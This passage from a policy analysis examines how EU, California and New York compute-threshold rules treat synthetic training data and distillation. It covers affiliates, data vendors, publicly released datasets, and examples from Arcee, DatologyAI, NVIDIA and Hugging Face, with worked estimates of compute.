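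A company that runs a teacher for others may also take on duties of its own. Under the guidelines, a developer can place a model on the EU market just by using it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A vendor that trained a large teacher and used it only to write datasets for European customers would arguably meet this description. If the reference developer moved its teacher into such a subsidiary, the subsidiary would be responsible for a model of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the group would at best avoid the duties for the student. A vendor that used another developer's open model would normally not have these duties, because it did not develop the teacher.

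### Affiliates in California and New York

California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries. Subsidiaries and sister companies qualify, but independent vendors do not.

The clause, however, concerns revenue. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million test that triggers the heavier duties. A rich company therefore can't avoid those duties by putting its model in a subsidiary that has no sales. Neither this clause nor New York's version adds the affiliates' compute together.

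For now this makes little difference to distillation, because both states leave out generation compute even when the developer runs the teacher itself. It would matter if either state began counting generation compute, but only the developer's own. Extending the affiliate clause from revenue to compute would then add sister companies' compute to the count, but not that of independent vendors.

Cooley reports that New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with their corporate names and certain beneficial owners, and to renew it at least every two years. California has no such requirement. Cooley does not list data suppliers among the statement's contents, so the statement might reveal a sister company but probably not a vendor.

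California would also have to reconcile a generation rule with the criteria for its yearly review of the law's definitions. Two of the criteria on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page are that coverage should be simple to determine and that parties other than the developer should be able to verify it. A count that includes a vendor's teacher model does badly on both, because even the developer may be unable to verify the count.

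### Formal partners

Casper and colleagues define a developer as the entity that creates a model, which can include several legal entities "in formal partnership". They chose this definition to stop companies from dividing one project among themselves and each reporting only a part. Unlike California's affiliate clause, it would cover two independent companies that had agreed by contract to build a model together.

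But sister companies don't need a contract, because their common owner can tell one to generate the data and the other to use it. A lawyer could then argue that no formal partnership exists. California's definition covers these companies because it depends on control. A law that treated companies as one developer if they were under common control or had agreed to develop a model together would cover both cases.

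Neither definition makes an ordinary dataset vendor part of the developer, which is sensible because a vendor may sell to a dozen competing developers. Casper and colleagues deal with vendors separately, through their rule that purchases count. They acknowledge that detailed standards would still have to cover looser collaborations, such as crowdsourced training.

### Bought data in the Commission's draft and final guidelines

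The Commission considered the problem of bought data before it wrote the final guidelines. In an April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, recognised that a provider may be unable to calculate generation compute if it used another developer's model or got the dataset from a third party. It added that developers often generate several outputs to get one good training example, and that a buyer may not know the rejection rate. The AI Office proposed letting providers use "reasonable estimates" when precise information was impractical to get, as long as they documented their method. It expected this approach to change as technology developed.

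The final guidelines of July 2025 omit this passage. They still require counting discarded data, but their example is a developer that knows it generated 100 samples and kept 10. They give no method for a buyer that knows only about the 10 that were kept.

The Commission kept most of the flexibility in a more general form. Any estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, and providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider that notifies the Commission must also describe any approximations it made where precise information was unavailable. The working paper was stricter about approximations in general and automatically accepted only those that changed the result by less than 5%. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two documents, notes the 30% margin and the new examples on synthetic data but does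 not mention that the Commission dropped the passage on third parties.

The Commission more likely left out a special provision because it thought the general margin made one unnecessary than because it wanted to tighten the rules, so that a buyer must either obtain the vendor's figures or not use the data. It would be surprising for the Commission to impose that burden without saying so. A later version of the guidelines, if one exists, might settle the matter. Mayer Brown also mentions April 28, 2026, but its other date for the guidelines is doubtful.

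### Estimating the compute behind a bought dataset

Suppose a company buys the reference dataset and trains the 30-billion-parameter student on it. The vendor says that it generated 10 trillion tokens and kept 5 trillion, but discloses only that its teacher has between 40 billion and 400 billion active parameters. If the teacher has 40 billion, generation took 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the student's total is 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. If it has 400 billion, generation took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total is 1.16 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

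The 30% margin is too narrow to cover this range. If the buyer reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin would run from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the true figure could be lower or higher. A single estimate would be safe only if the buyer knew that the teacher had at least about 132 billion parameters. The buyer could then report 8.9 × 10²⁴, which would be within 30% of the true figure for any teacher between 132 billion and 400 billion parameters. That estimate is also below the threshold.

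Most honest guesses would also be below the 10²⁵ threshold, because the total exceeds it only if the teacher has more than 320 billion parameters. If every size in the vendor's range is equally likely, the chance of that is about 22%. If sizes are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which better reflects how widely model sizes vary, the chance is about 10%. A buyer could therefore say in good faith that the student was probably below the threshold, even if the teacher had 400 billion parameters. A company that ran the same teacher itself would have to report 1.16 × 10²⁵.

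The uncertainty grows if the vendor won't disclose how much it discarded.

| Teacher's active parameters | Vendor kept everything | Vendor kept half | Vendor kept a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 130 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 400 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.96 × 10²⁵ |

A buyer that counted only the tokens it received would stay below the threshold with any teacher in the vendor's range, which is why the working paper mentions the rejection rate.

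An inheritance rule would produce a wider range of possible totals but less doubt about the outcome. If the teacher had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the student's total would be between 9.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The buyer could be wrong about the total by a factor of six and still be fairly sure which side of the threshold it was on, because it would be below the threshold only if the teacher had fewer than about 46 billion parameters.

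Under a generation rule, a buyer near the threshold has a reason not to ask about the teacher model's size. EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it, so a buyer that never learns the teacher's size may never notify. Not asking still carries some risk, because a model above 10²⁵ FLOP falls into the systemic-risk category as soon as it crosses the threshold, even if its provider finds out later. The Commission can designate the model and fine a provider that failed to notify.

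Lawmakers could reverse the incentive by telling buyers to assume the largest plausible teacher unless the vendor documents a smaller one. The buyer in the example would then start from an estimate of 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a vendor with a 40-billion-parameter teacher could attract that buyer by disclosing the teacher's size. The EU guidelines provide a fallback for companies that modify another company's model without knowing its original training compute, but they provide none for synthetic data. A high default would mostly hurt buyers whose vendors used a closed model and don't know its size. Supplier certificates might help if a regulator could check them.

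### Working backwards from the price

Casper and colleagues also suggest estimating the compute behind a purchase from what is known about the product and the market price of computing, which they compare to how accountants estimate the fair value of assets that have no exact price. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, a dollar buys about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the reference dataset cost $9 million, the buyer could infer that generating it took at most about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that the vendor paid this rate and did not sell at a loss. The actual figure would be lower because the price would also cover staff costs and profit.

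Estimating compute from the price works much less well when a vendor sells the same dataset repeatedly. Ten buyers might pay $1 million each, which would give an estimate of 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP per purchase and a total of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each student. Yet every student learned from text that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. The price estimate unintentionally turns a generation rule into something like a sharing rule.

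Prices are more useful for the separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues propose. They point out that a buyer may not know how much compute an outside provider used, but the amount it paid is unambiguous and can be audited. This holds when the two companies are independent, but a subsidiary could sell its parent the reference dataset for one dollar, and an auditor would find a genuine invoice. Tax authorities have a similar problem with companies that trade within their own group, and usually require them to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. A cost threshold for AI would need the same rule.

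### Arcee AI, DatologyAI and the market for training data

Developers already buy synthetic data in very large quantities. The best-documented deal is between Arcee AI, an American company that releases open models, and DatologyAI, which prepares training data for other companies. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that DatologyAI curated all of the pre-training data for Arcee's Trinity models and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. A generation rule would count the rewriting even though, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*, the aim was to condense existing text, not to train a small model to imitate a larger one.

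Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute was 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report's description of the data does not give the size of the model used for rewriting, so an outsider estimating the generation compute has the same problem as the buyer in the example above.

We can still roughly estimate the compute used to generate the data. DatologyAI's web method builds on *BeyondWeb*, which found that small rephrasing models worked well. An 8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, or about twice that if it also read 8 trillion tokens of source text. Trinity Large's total would then be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the total to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the rewriting model would have needed about 270 billion active parameters, unless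 DatologyAI discarded much of its output.

The hardware DatologyAI used provides a second check. The company reports clusters of up to 2,048 H100s but doesn't say how long it ran them. At half of peak speed, the full cluster would have needed about 99 days to take Trinity Large past the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Arcee almost certainly didn't need to move data generation to a vendor to stay below it.

Arcee did have commercial reasons to outsource. It had previously fine-tuned other companies' models and was training its own from scratch for the first time. According to DatologyAI, Arcee already had expertise in training and infrastructure, but data quality had become its main limitation, and it had to choose between building a data pipeline and hiring a company that had one. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, says in the same account that outsourcing let the company concentrate on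 infrastructure, reliability and efficiency. The account is a customer testimonial, so it is bound to be flattering, but the reasons are plausible. Generating trillions of tokens requires software that can spread the work over many different chips, and a vendor can reuse that software for its next customer.

The companies also tested the arrangement on a small model before relying on it for a large one. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* describes AFM-4.5B, trained on about 8 trillion tokens curated with DatologyAI, as an experiment to see whether Arcee could do this at all. Two later models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, were trained on the same 10-trillion-token mix, which reused the AFM-4.5B data. A generation rule would count the compute used to generate any synthetic part of that mix in full for each model, while a sharing rule would divide it among the models.

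Besides outsourcing its data, Arcee worked with Prime Intellect on computing and with OpenRouter, among others, on distribution, according to NVIDIA. A regulator checking the compute count for Trinity Large might therefore need Prime Intellect's records for the training run and DatologyAI's for the synthetic text. Arcee trained on only 17 trillion tokens of a 20-trillion-token mix. Under the Commission's approach to discarded data, it should probably also count the compute used to generate the synthetic text in the unused 3 trillion tokens.

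Larger companies also buy from this market, and sometimes acquire a vendor. Wired reported in March 2025 that Nvidia had acquired Gretel, a synthetic-data company, for more than $320 million. Such a purchase makes the vendor an affiliate. If a law counted affiliates' compute but not vendors', the buyer's compute totals could rise even if the vendor kept making data the same way.

Developers also buy training environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Outsourcing an environment moves less computation out of the developer's count than outsourcing text does. The vendor may use a model to write the tasks, but the student model still has to attempt them, usually on the developer's own chips.

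None of these deals looks like an attempt to game the rules. It would be more suspicious if a developer transferred its own teacher model, chips and staff to a new company and then bought back the output, because the developer would gain nothing it did not already have. The EU's transparency rules would give outsiders some chance of noticing such an arrangement. According to PYMNTS, providers must publish a summary of their training data that lists private datasets, including those obtained through data intermediaries. PYMNTS mentions no requirement to state how much computation was used to make them.

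### How companies moved their emissions

Climate policy has a longer record of companies moving regulated work elsewhere. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) studies California's cap-and-trade programme, which requires large emitters in the state to hold permits for their greenhouse gases. It compares emissions from individual plants across the United States before and after the programme began. Companies that had difficulty raising money shifted production and emissions from California to similar plants they owned in other states, where they had spare capacity, and their total emissions rose. Companies that could raise money more easily neither shifted production nor reduced their total emissions.

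A developer that moved its teacher model to a sister company would be doing something similar, probably at lower cost. A manufacturer needs a suitable plant with spare capacity, while a subsidiary can rent chips or take over the ones its parent already uses. The finding about money also fits the earlier estimate that mid-sized developers have the most reason to restructure.

The working paper *Outsourcing Climate Change*, by Dai, Duan, Liang and colleagues, found that American companies outsourced part of their carbon emissions to foreign suppliers, which is the equivalent of the vendor route. The effect of regulation is harder to isolate in this case because companies also buy from abroad when it is cheaper, just as Arcee had good reasons unrelated to regulation for using DatologyAI.

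The comparison has limits. California's programme applies to emissions inside the state, so a company could escape it by moving production elsewhere. The EU's rule on private synthetic data applies wherever the teacher ran, because it depends on what the student learned from. Emitters also pay for every tonne, so moving even a small part of their production saves them money, whereas a developer gains only if the move takes its student below the threshold.

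Bartram, Hou and Kim could detect the shift because large plants in every American state report their emissions to the federal government. Data vendors publish nothing comparable. Even DatologyAI, which had reason to advertise the scale of its work for Arcee, gave the size of its largest cluster but not how many hours it ran.

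## Publishing or withholding synthetic datasets

A developer that generates its own training data can also lower its compute count by publishing the data. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so if the reference developer publishes its dataset, the student's total falls from 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.6 × 10²⁴, even though the teacher, the text and the student stay the same. In California and New York, publishing does not affect the total, because generation compute is not counted there.

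Publishing the data ends the developer's exclusive use of it, so it pays only if the duties avoided would cost more than that exclusivity is worth. But the developer may need to publish only part of the data. The student is over the EU threshold by 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the generation compute. If the developer published 1 trillion of its 5 trillion tokens, along with the 1 trillion it discarded while making them, the total would drop to 10²⁵ FLOP, which is not above the threshold. All tokens from the same teacher count equally under the rule, so the developer could choose the trillion least useful to rivals.

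Exclusive data can be worth a lot. In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI reports that a model with 8 billion parameters reached a given accuracy 2.7 times as fast on DatologyAI's data as on an open synthetic dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. DatologyAI sells data preparation, and the models trained on only 180 billion tokens, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. If it did hold, the better data would save about $2.5 million of the reference student's $4 million training cost, and about $70 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Publishing the data would let rivals make the same savings, so a company has much more to lose by publishing if its rivals train models that large.

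The table shows the same student's total under three ways of treating public data.

| Treatment of public data | Developer keeps its dataset private | Developer publishes it | Another company downloads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Exempt, unless the same developer released it in the past six months | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ at first, 3.6 × 10²⁴ later | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
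| Counted | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ |

### Arguments for the exemption

The Commission made the exemption because public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A developer that scrapes billions of web pages takes in machine-generated text without knowing it, and nobody could calculate the compute used to produce that text. Erben and colleagues add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that even an auditor with access to a dataset would struggle to tell whether it contains synthetic text and which model generated that text.

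This is a good argument for exempting scraped text, but a weak one for exempting a dataset that its publisher labels as synthetic. It is weakest for data from a developer that ran the teacher itself and knows exactly how much text it generated. The EU exemption covers all three cases because it does not depend on who made the data or whether the user recognises it as synthetic.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources for two reasons. Records of where open models and datasets came from are often too patchy to support a compute estimate. Open resources are also available to everyone, so they set what the paper calls a "zero-effort floor" for capabilities. Counting the compute behind a public dataset against one user does not make the dataset any less available.

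The second reason works less well when a developer publishes its own data, because the developer itself has then raised the floor. Publication gives everyone the reference teacher's text, which only one company had before, and that includes people the law does not cover. An exemption can therefore reward a company for spreading a powerful model's output. "Zero-effort" is also an overstatement, since somebody still has to spend about $4 million on training to turn the text into a model like the reference student. Casper and colleagues avoid part of the problem by exempting only what a developer gets free from others, a condition the Commission did not set.

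Publishing a synthetic dataset mainly to lower the compute count would be gaming the rule, since the student model stays as capable as before. But unlike moving a teacher model into a subsidiary, publishing lets researchers inspect the data and smaller companies train on it. Lawmakers who value openness might accept some gaming for these benefits, provided developers actually share the data.

### What counts as publicly accessible

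The guidelines do not define "publicly accessible" for data. The closest guidance is for open-source models, whose developers are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties. The Commission considers such a model accessible if anyone may obtain it free of charge and without restrictions other than reasonable security measures, such as user verification. The licence must allow nearly any use, which rules out research-only licences and those that require companies with many users to get a separate licence. The Commission treats collecting personal data in return for access like a charge, unless the data is used only for security.

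This test would be fairly strict if applied to datasets, but the Commission wrote it to interpret a different phrase, "free and open-source licence". There is a good case for reading "publicly accessible" more loosely, so that a dataset qualifies if the public can access it, whatever its licence allows. Most web pages are under copyright and have no open licence, yet they are the kind of data the Commission had in mind when it called synthetic text hard to distinguish.

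The definition matters for a collection that NVIDIA released in August 2025, which easily passes the loose test but could fail the strict one because of its conditions on access and use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* calls the repository publicly accessible, but users must share their contact details and confirm that they will use the data only for training models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Datasets* describes the company's open datasets as having permissive licences, whereas ScanCode, a database of software licences, lists the NVIDIA (2025) agreement under "Proprietary Free".

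Disqualifying a dataset for allowing only training would be odd, since a compute count is about training. A definition written for data could instead cover any dataset that all developers, including commercial rivals, can download for free and train on. NVIDIA's collection would probably qualify, and a research-only dataset would not.

The licences of the generating models can complicate even this test. NVIDIA warns that if a company distributes a model trained on the collection, the model may fall under the licence terms of Qwen and DeepSeek, the Chinese models that generated some of the text. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another developer's model trained partly on this data, treats the warning as a firm condition. A rival that could not accept those terms could not freely use the data, even though NVIDIA had published it.

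### Publication that shares very little

Under a loose definition, a developer could publish its data in a way that helps almost no one. It might put the files on a page that search engines don't index, or limit download speeds so much that nobody could fetch 5 trillion tokens (about 20 terabytes of text). Outsiders might not learn that the dataset existed until the developer published its summary of training data, which the European Commission requires only by the time the model reaches the EU market.

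Neither argument for the exemption applies to this kind of publication. No other developer would scrape an unlisted page by accident, and data that nobody can practically use does not make a capability widely available. Both arguments are therefore reasons to consider actual use as well as formal access. NVIDIA's data would do well on that test, since the page for Nemotron-CC-v2, the largest part of the August collection, listed about 27,000 downloads in a month, and at least one other developer, the maker of EngGPT2, trained on part of the collection.

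The guidelines also do not specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay public. The requirement to count compute applies if a model "is trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible", which suggests that releasing the data after training would be too late. A developer could satisfy the wording by releasing it the day before training. Rivals would still have to find the dataset, test it and plan a training run around it, so the developer would keep much of its lead.

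If the exemption covers only tokens that the public can see, the compute used to generate discarded tokens still counts toward the student's total. Suppose the reference developer publishes the 5 trillion tokens it kept and deletes the other 5 trillion. The student's total is then 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the developer had kept only one token in ten, as in the Commission's example of selecting 10 samples out of 100, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

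The exemption probably covers the discarded tokens too. The Commission's reasoning for counting discarded private samples implies that the compute used to generate discarded tokens helped to produce the published ones, so it is part of the compute used to generate public data. A regulator that disagreed could require developers to publish everything, but developers would lose little by doing so, since most of the discarded text has little value.

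A developer could also publish the text but withhold the teacher's probabilities, so that rivals get only the less informative version of the teacher's output. The same forward passes would have produced both versions, and the guidelines have no rule for deciding whether that compute is public or private.

### The six-month rule

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may still want to count an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the new model. This is meant to stop a developer from publishing a partly finished model, such as a pre-trained base, and then leaving it out of the final model's count. Because the paper's definition of a developer includes formal partners, two companies could not escape the rule by agreeing by contract that one publishes and the other trains.

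Under this rule, the reference developer would gain nothing from publishing unless it waited half a year to start training its student. By then rivals would have used the data, and better teachers would probably be available. That delay may be enough to deter a developer training a single student. A company that regularly produces datasets would lose less, because it would usually have one just over six months old.

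The rule also depends on when development begins, and Casper and colleagues define development to include curating data. On a strict reading, creating a dataset for a particular student is part of that student's development, so its compute always counts, however early the developer publishes the dataset. The six-month window would then matter only for data that the developer originally made for another purpose. Developers would have a reason to describe their datasets as general research, and a regulator would need internal plans to show otherwise.

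NVIDIA's release dates illustrate how the rule would work. The company published its first large collection on August 18, 2025, alongside the small Nemotron Nano 2 models. It released more data with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that December and with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) the following June. If NVIDIA reused the August data in the December model, the rule would count it, because the two releases were only about four months apart. If NVIDIA reused the data in the June model, the answer would depend on whether development began before or after February 18, 2026, which outsiders cannot tell from the release dates.

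For the first six months, the publisher's student would count as 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while an identical student trained by an outsider would count as 3.6 × 10²⁴. The difference may look unfair to the publisher, but it reflects extra compute that only the publisher used. The publisher would be no worse off than if it had kept the data private, so the rule removes a reward for publishing without adding a penalty.

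### Counting open data in full

If lawmakers dropped the exemption altogether, publishing would no longer lower anyone's count, and downloading a synthetic dataset would raise the user's. A company that trained the 30-billion-parameter student on the downloaded reference dataset would have a systemic-risk model because of computation somebody else had done. Like the buyer of a private dataset, it might not have the figures to calculate its count. A cautious company near the threshold might avoid open synthetic data, or use it only when the publisher had documented it thoroughly.

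If rules counted distillation compute, publishers of synthetic datasets would get requests for records from users who had paid them nothing. NVIDIA lists 17 models used to generate the August collection but gives token counts for individual models only for the web portion. A large company could produce better records, but a university group might not have the staff. If publishers also risked liability for wrong figures, some would probably withhold their data. Vendors of paid datasets have the same problem with records, but they have revenue to pay for the work.

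Every user of the dataset would also count the same generation compute in its own total. If a hundred companies each trained a model on the reference dataset, they would together report 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for generating data that took only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. That may be acceptable if the aim is to judge each model's capabilities, but it would badly inflate any estimate of how much compute the industry uses.

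The rule also could not cover synthetic text that nobody had labelled. A company that downloaded a well-documented dataset would have to count it, while one that scraped an unlabelled copy from the web could truthfully say it did not know the text was synthetic. Publishers who wanted others to use their data would therefore have a reason not to label it. The Joint Research Centre's test avoids this problem, but only because it excludes private synthetic text as well.

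### NVIDIA's and Hugging Face's open datasets

NVIDIA has published some of the largest open synthetic datasets. The company says its original Nemotron-CC dataset included about 2 trillion synthetic tokens. Its August 2025 collection has 6.6 trillion tokens and includes most of the data the company used to pre-train Nemotron Nano 2. About half of the collection is ordinary web text. Another 2.5 trillion tokens are rewritten web pages, questions and answers based on them, and translations. The rest covers mathematics, code and reasoning, and includes problems with step-by-step solutions generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

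NVIDIA's later releases have been more specialised. The December 2025 data included 2.5 trillion new English tokens, some of them synthetic, and examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In June 2026, NVIDIA added synthetic legal texts and exercises in factual recall and moral scenarios. In one experiment, adding the legal data to pre-training raised a model's average accuracy on a test of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. NVIDIA is therefore giving away data of some commercial value.

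Hugging Face released the FinePhrase dataset in April 2026. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* explains that a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the dataset's 486 billion tokens by rewriting web pages as mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. In tests on small student models, FinePhrase outperformed older synthetic datasets, including REWIRE, which a model with 70 billion parameters had written.

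| Dataset | Synthetic tokens | Generating model | Estimated generation FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Nemotron-CC-v2 | 2.5 trillion | Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.4 × 10²² |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Reference dataset | 10 trillion, half discarded | 400 billion parameters | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The Nemotron-CC-v2 estimate uses NVIDIA's token counts. Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, generated 1.63 trillion tokens using about 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated another 879 billion tokens using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, since it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Processing the source pages might double the total, and NVIDIA's counts do not include discarded text. Even doubled, the total is less than 1% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

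The rest of the August collection, about 720 billion tokens, has no such breakdown, but the documentation supports an upper estimate. Of the models NVIDIA lists, the one that uses the most parameters per token uses 340 billion. If that model had generated all 720 billion tokens, it would have taken 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole collection would then total about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 5% of the threshold, again excluding source text and discarded output.

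Estimating compute from hardware use can give a very different result. Hugging Face used about 14,700 H100 hours to generate FinePhrase. If the chips had run at half their peak speed, they would have performed 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, 16 times the estimate in the table. They ran at about 3% of peak, counting only the tokens they generated, because a chip generating text often waits for data from memory. The corresponding figure for REWIRE is about 4.5%.

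The $9 million estimate for generating the reference dataset assumes half of peak speed, so it may be far too low. At REWIRE's rate, generation would cost about $100 million. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because REWIRE's model also read each page and planned its rewriting, and the token count may leave out that work. Still, a higher generation cost means that a rival saves more by downloading the data, which gives the developer more reason to keep it private.

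The exemption also removes very little compute at present, because the generating models are small. Without it, a user of FinePhrase would add less than a thousandth of the EU threshold to its total. Even DatologyAI's work for Arcee, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* calls one of the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind, probably took a small fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP. If this compute counted, collecting records would be a bigger burden than the compute itself, but lawmakers could avoid most of that burden by ignoring datasets below some minimum.

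### Whether regulation has affected a release

None of these releases mentions a compute rule. NVIDIA says it wants the community to use its data to improve open models. As a chip maker, it presumably also benefits when more companies train models. The Hugging Face researchers published their dataset, prompts and code so that others could examine and repeat the work.

NVIDIA probably didn't time its August 2025 release to the EU's duties, which had begun 16 days earlier. The company had already published the original Nemotron-CC before the Commission issued its guidelines. It also had little to gain from exempting the August collection's compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters per token, so its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens. Adding the upper estimate of compute for the whole collection would lower that to about 29 trillion. The exemption could therefore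 change the model's status only if NVIDIA had trained it on between about 29 and 30 trillion tokens.

Copyright law had a clearer influence. NVIDIA says it wrote its data agreement to limit users to activities that American law protects as fair use, such as training models. Under a strict definition of public access, this restriction might disqualify the dataset.

The EU's disclosure rules could also influence future releases. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to give more detail about public datasets than about private ones, and to name large public datasets. Providers need to list private datasets obtained from third parties only if these are already publicly known or the provider wants them to be. Data licensed commercially from rightsholders is subject to separate disclosure requirements, which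 are also limited. These differences probably give developers little reason to withhold their own synthetic datasets, because PYMNTS describes the section on public data as covering datasets compiled by third parties. A developer's own dataset would more naturally belong under synthetic data, where the provider names or describes the teacher whether or not it publishes the text.

Withholding would be harder to detect than publication, because companies rarely announce datasets they decide not to release. Under the EU exemption, publishers also have no compute-related reason to withhold data. If companies ever do keep data private for fear of compute rules, the first signs would more likely appear in a jurisdiction that counts open data in full, and none of the laws and bills described here clearly does so.

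## Advantages for companies that own large teachers

Suppose two companies, an owner and an entrant, plan to sell the reference student in Europe. The owner trained the 400-billion-parameter teacher and sells it in Europe too, so the owner already has systemic-risk duties. The entrant has never trained a large model and buys the same 5 trillion tokens of the teacher's text. Their students are identical, but a high compute count would cost the entrant more, because the owner already has the staff, tests and security that the duties require.

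| Counting rule | Owner's student | Entrant's student | Effect at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Neither student has systemic-risk duties |
| Generation | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | The entrant has these duties for the first time, the owner for a second model |
| Inheritance | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | The same as under the generation rule |
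| Sharing among a company's own students, of which the owner has nine | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | Only the entrant's student has the duties |

### What each rule does to an entrant

The generation rule already takes this entrant's student over the threshold, so the inheritance rule matters more to companies that make little use of a large teacher. If the entrant bought only 1 trillion tokens and the vendor had discarded nothing, its student's total would be 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the generation rule and 5.24 × 10²⁵ under the inheritance rule. Buying less text would not help under the inheritance rule, because even a thousand tokens would add all of the teacher's training compute.

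Under the generation rule, both companies could get below the threshold by using slightly less text, but the entrant would need its vendor's figures to know how much less.

The sharing rule favours companies with many products only if each company divides the teacher's compute among its own students. If companies had to divide it among everyone's students, the owner's nine students and the entrant's one would each count as 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The entrant would then benefit from the owner's many students, if it could find out how many there were.

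Under the generation rule, neither the owner nor the entrant counts the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the owner used to train the teacher. The owner therefore has an advantage only over companies that can't get a teacher's output at all. According to the formulas of Busbridge and colleagues, such a company could match the student by training on about 55 trillion tokens of ordinary text, but all 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of that training would count under every rule.

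Under the student-only rule, the company without a teacher has a count almost three times as high as the owner's for a model of the same quality. Under the generation rule, its count is slightly lower than the owner's, though the owner's would be lower in a more typical pipeline with less generated text. Under the inheritance rule, the owner's count is six times as high as the other company's. An inheritance rule thus hurts entrants that borrow a teacher. It helps entrants that train without one if they can find enough good text, though their models might still be worse at reasoning.

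### The owner's small models

An inheritance rule would also have a drawback for owners. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Under a student-only rule, these versions can stay below the threshold even when the teacher is far above it, but an inheritance rule would put them above it too.

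Suppose, for illustration, that systemic-risk duties cost a company $4 million a year for staff and security that cover all its models, plus $1 million for each model. The entrant would pay $5 million for a student that cost about $13 million to make. The owner already pays the $4 million, so the same student would add only $1 million. Inheritance would therefore cost an owner with ten students $10 million, twice the entrant's bill, but the entrant would pay five times as much per student.

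A large laboratory could easily afford the cost of compliance. Delay could matter more if a law required weeks of testing before each release, because the laboratory would have ten releases to test. It could save time by reusing the teacher's test results, since the teacher can already do most of what the student can. A new entrant has no right to see those results. If lawmakers counted a teacher's compute toward its students' totals, they could also require the teacher's provider to share its safety test results with the customers it allows to distil.

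In some cases, EU law may already prevent companies from avoiding systemic-risk duties by distilling their own teachers. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) interpret the Commission's guidelines as making a distilled model part of the teacher's lifecycle if the teacher's provider does the distilling, but not if another company does. On that reading, the owner's student has systemic-risk duties regardless of its own compute count.

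The EU may treat entrants more leniently than incumbents when a student trains briefly and only on the teacher's text. Such a student may not count as a new model, though the reference student probably does. If it learned from 2 trillion tokens selected from 4 trillion, its total compute would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outside company could sell it without systemic-risk duties, but the teacher's owner might not be able to.

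### Keeping the teacher off the market

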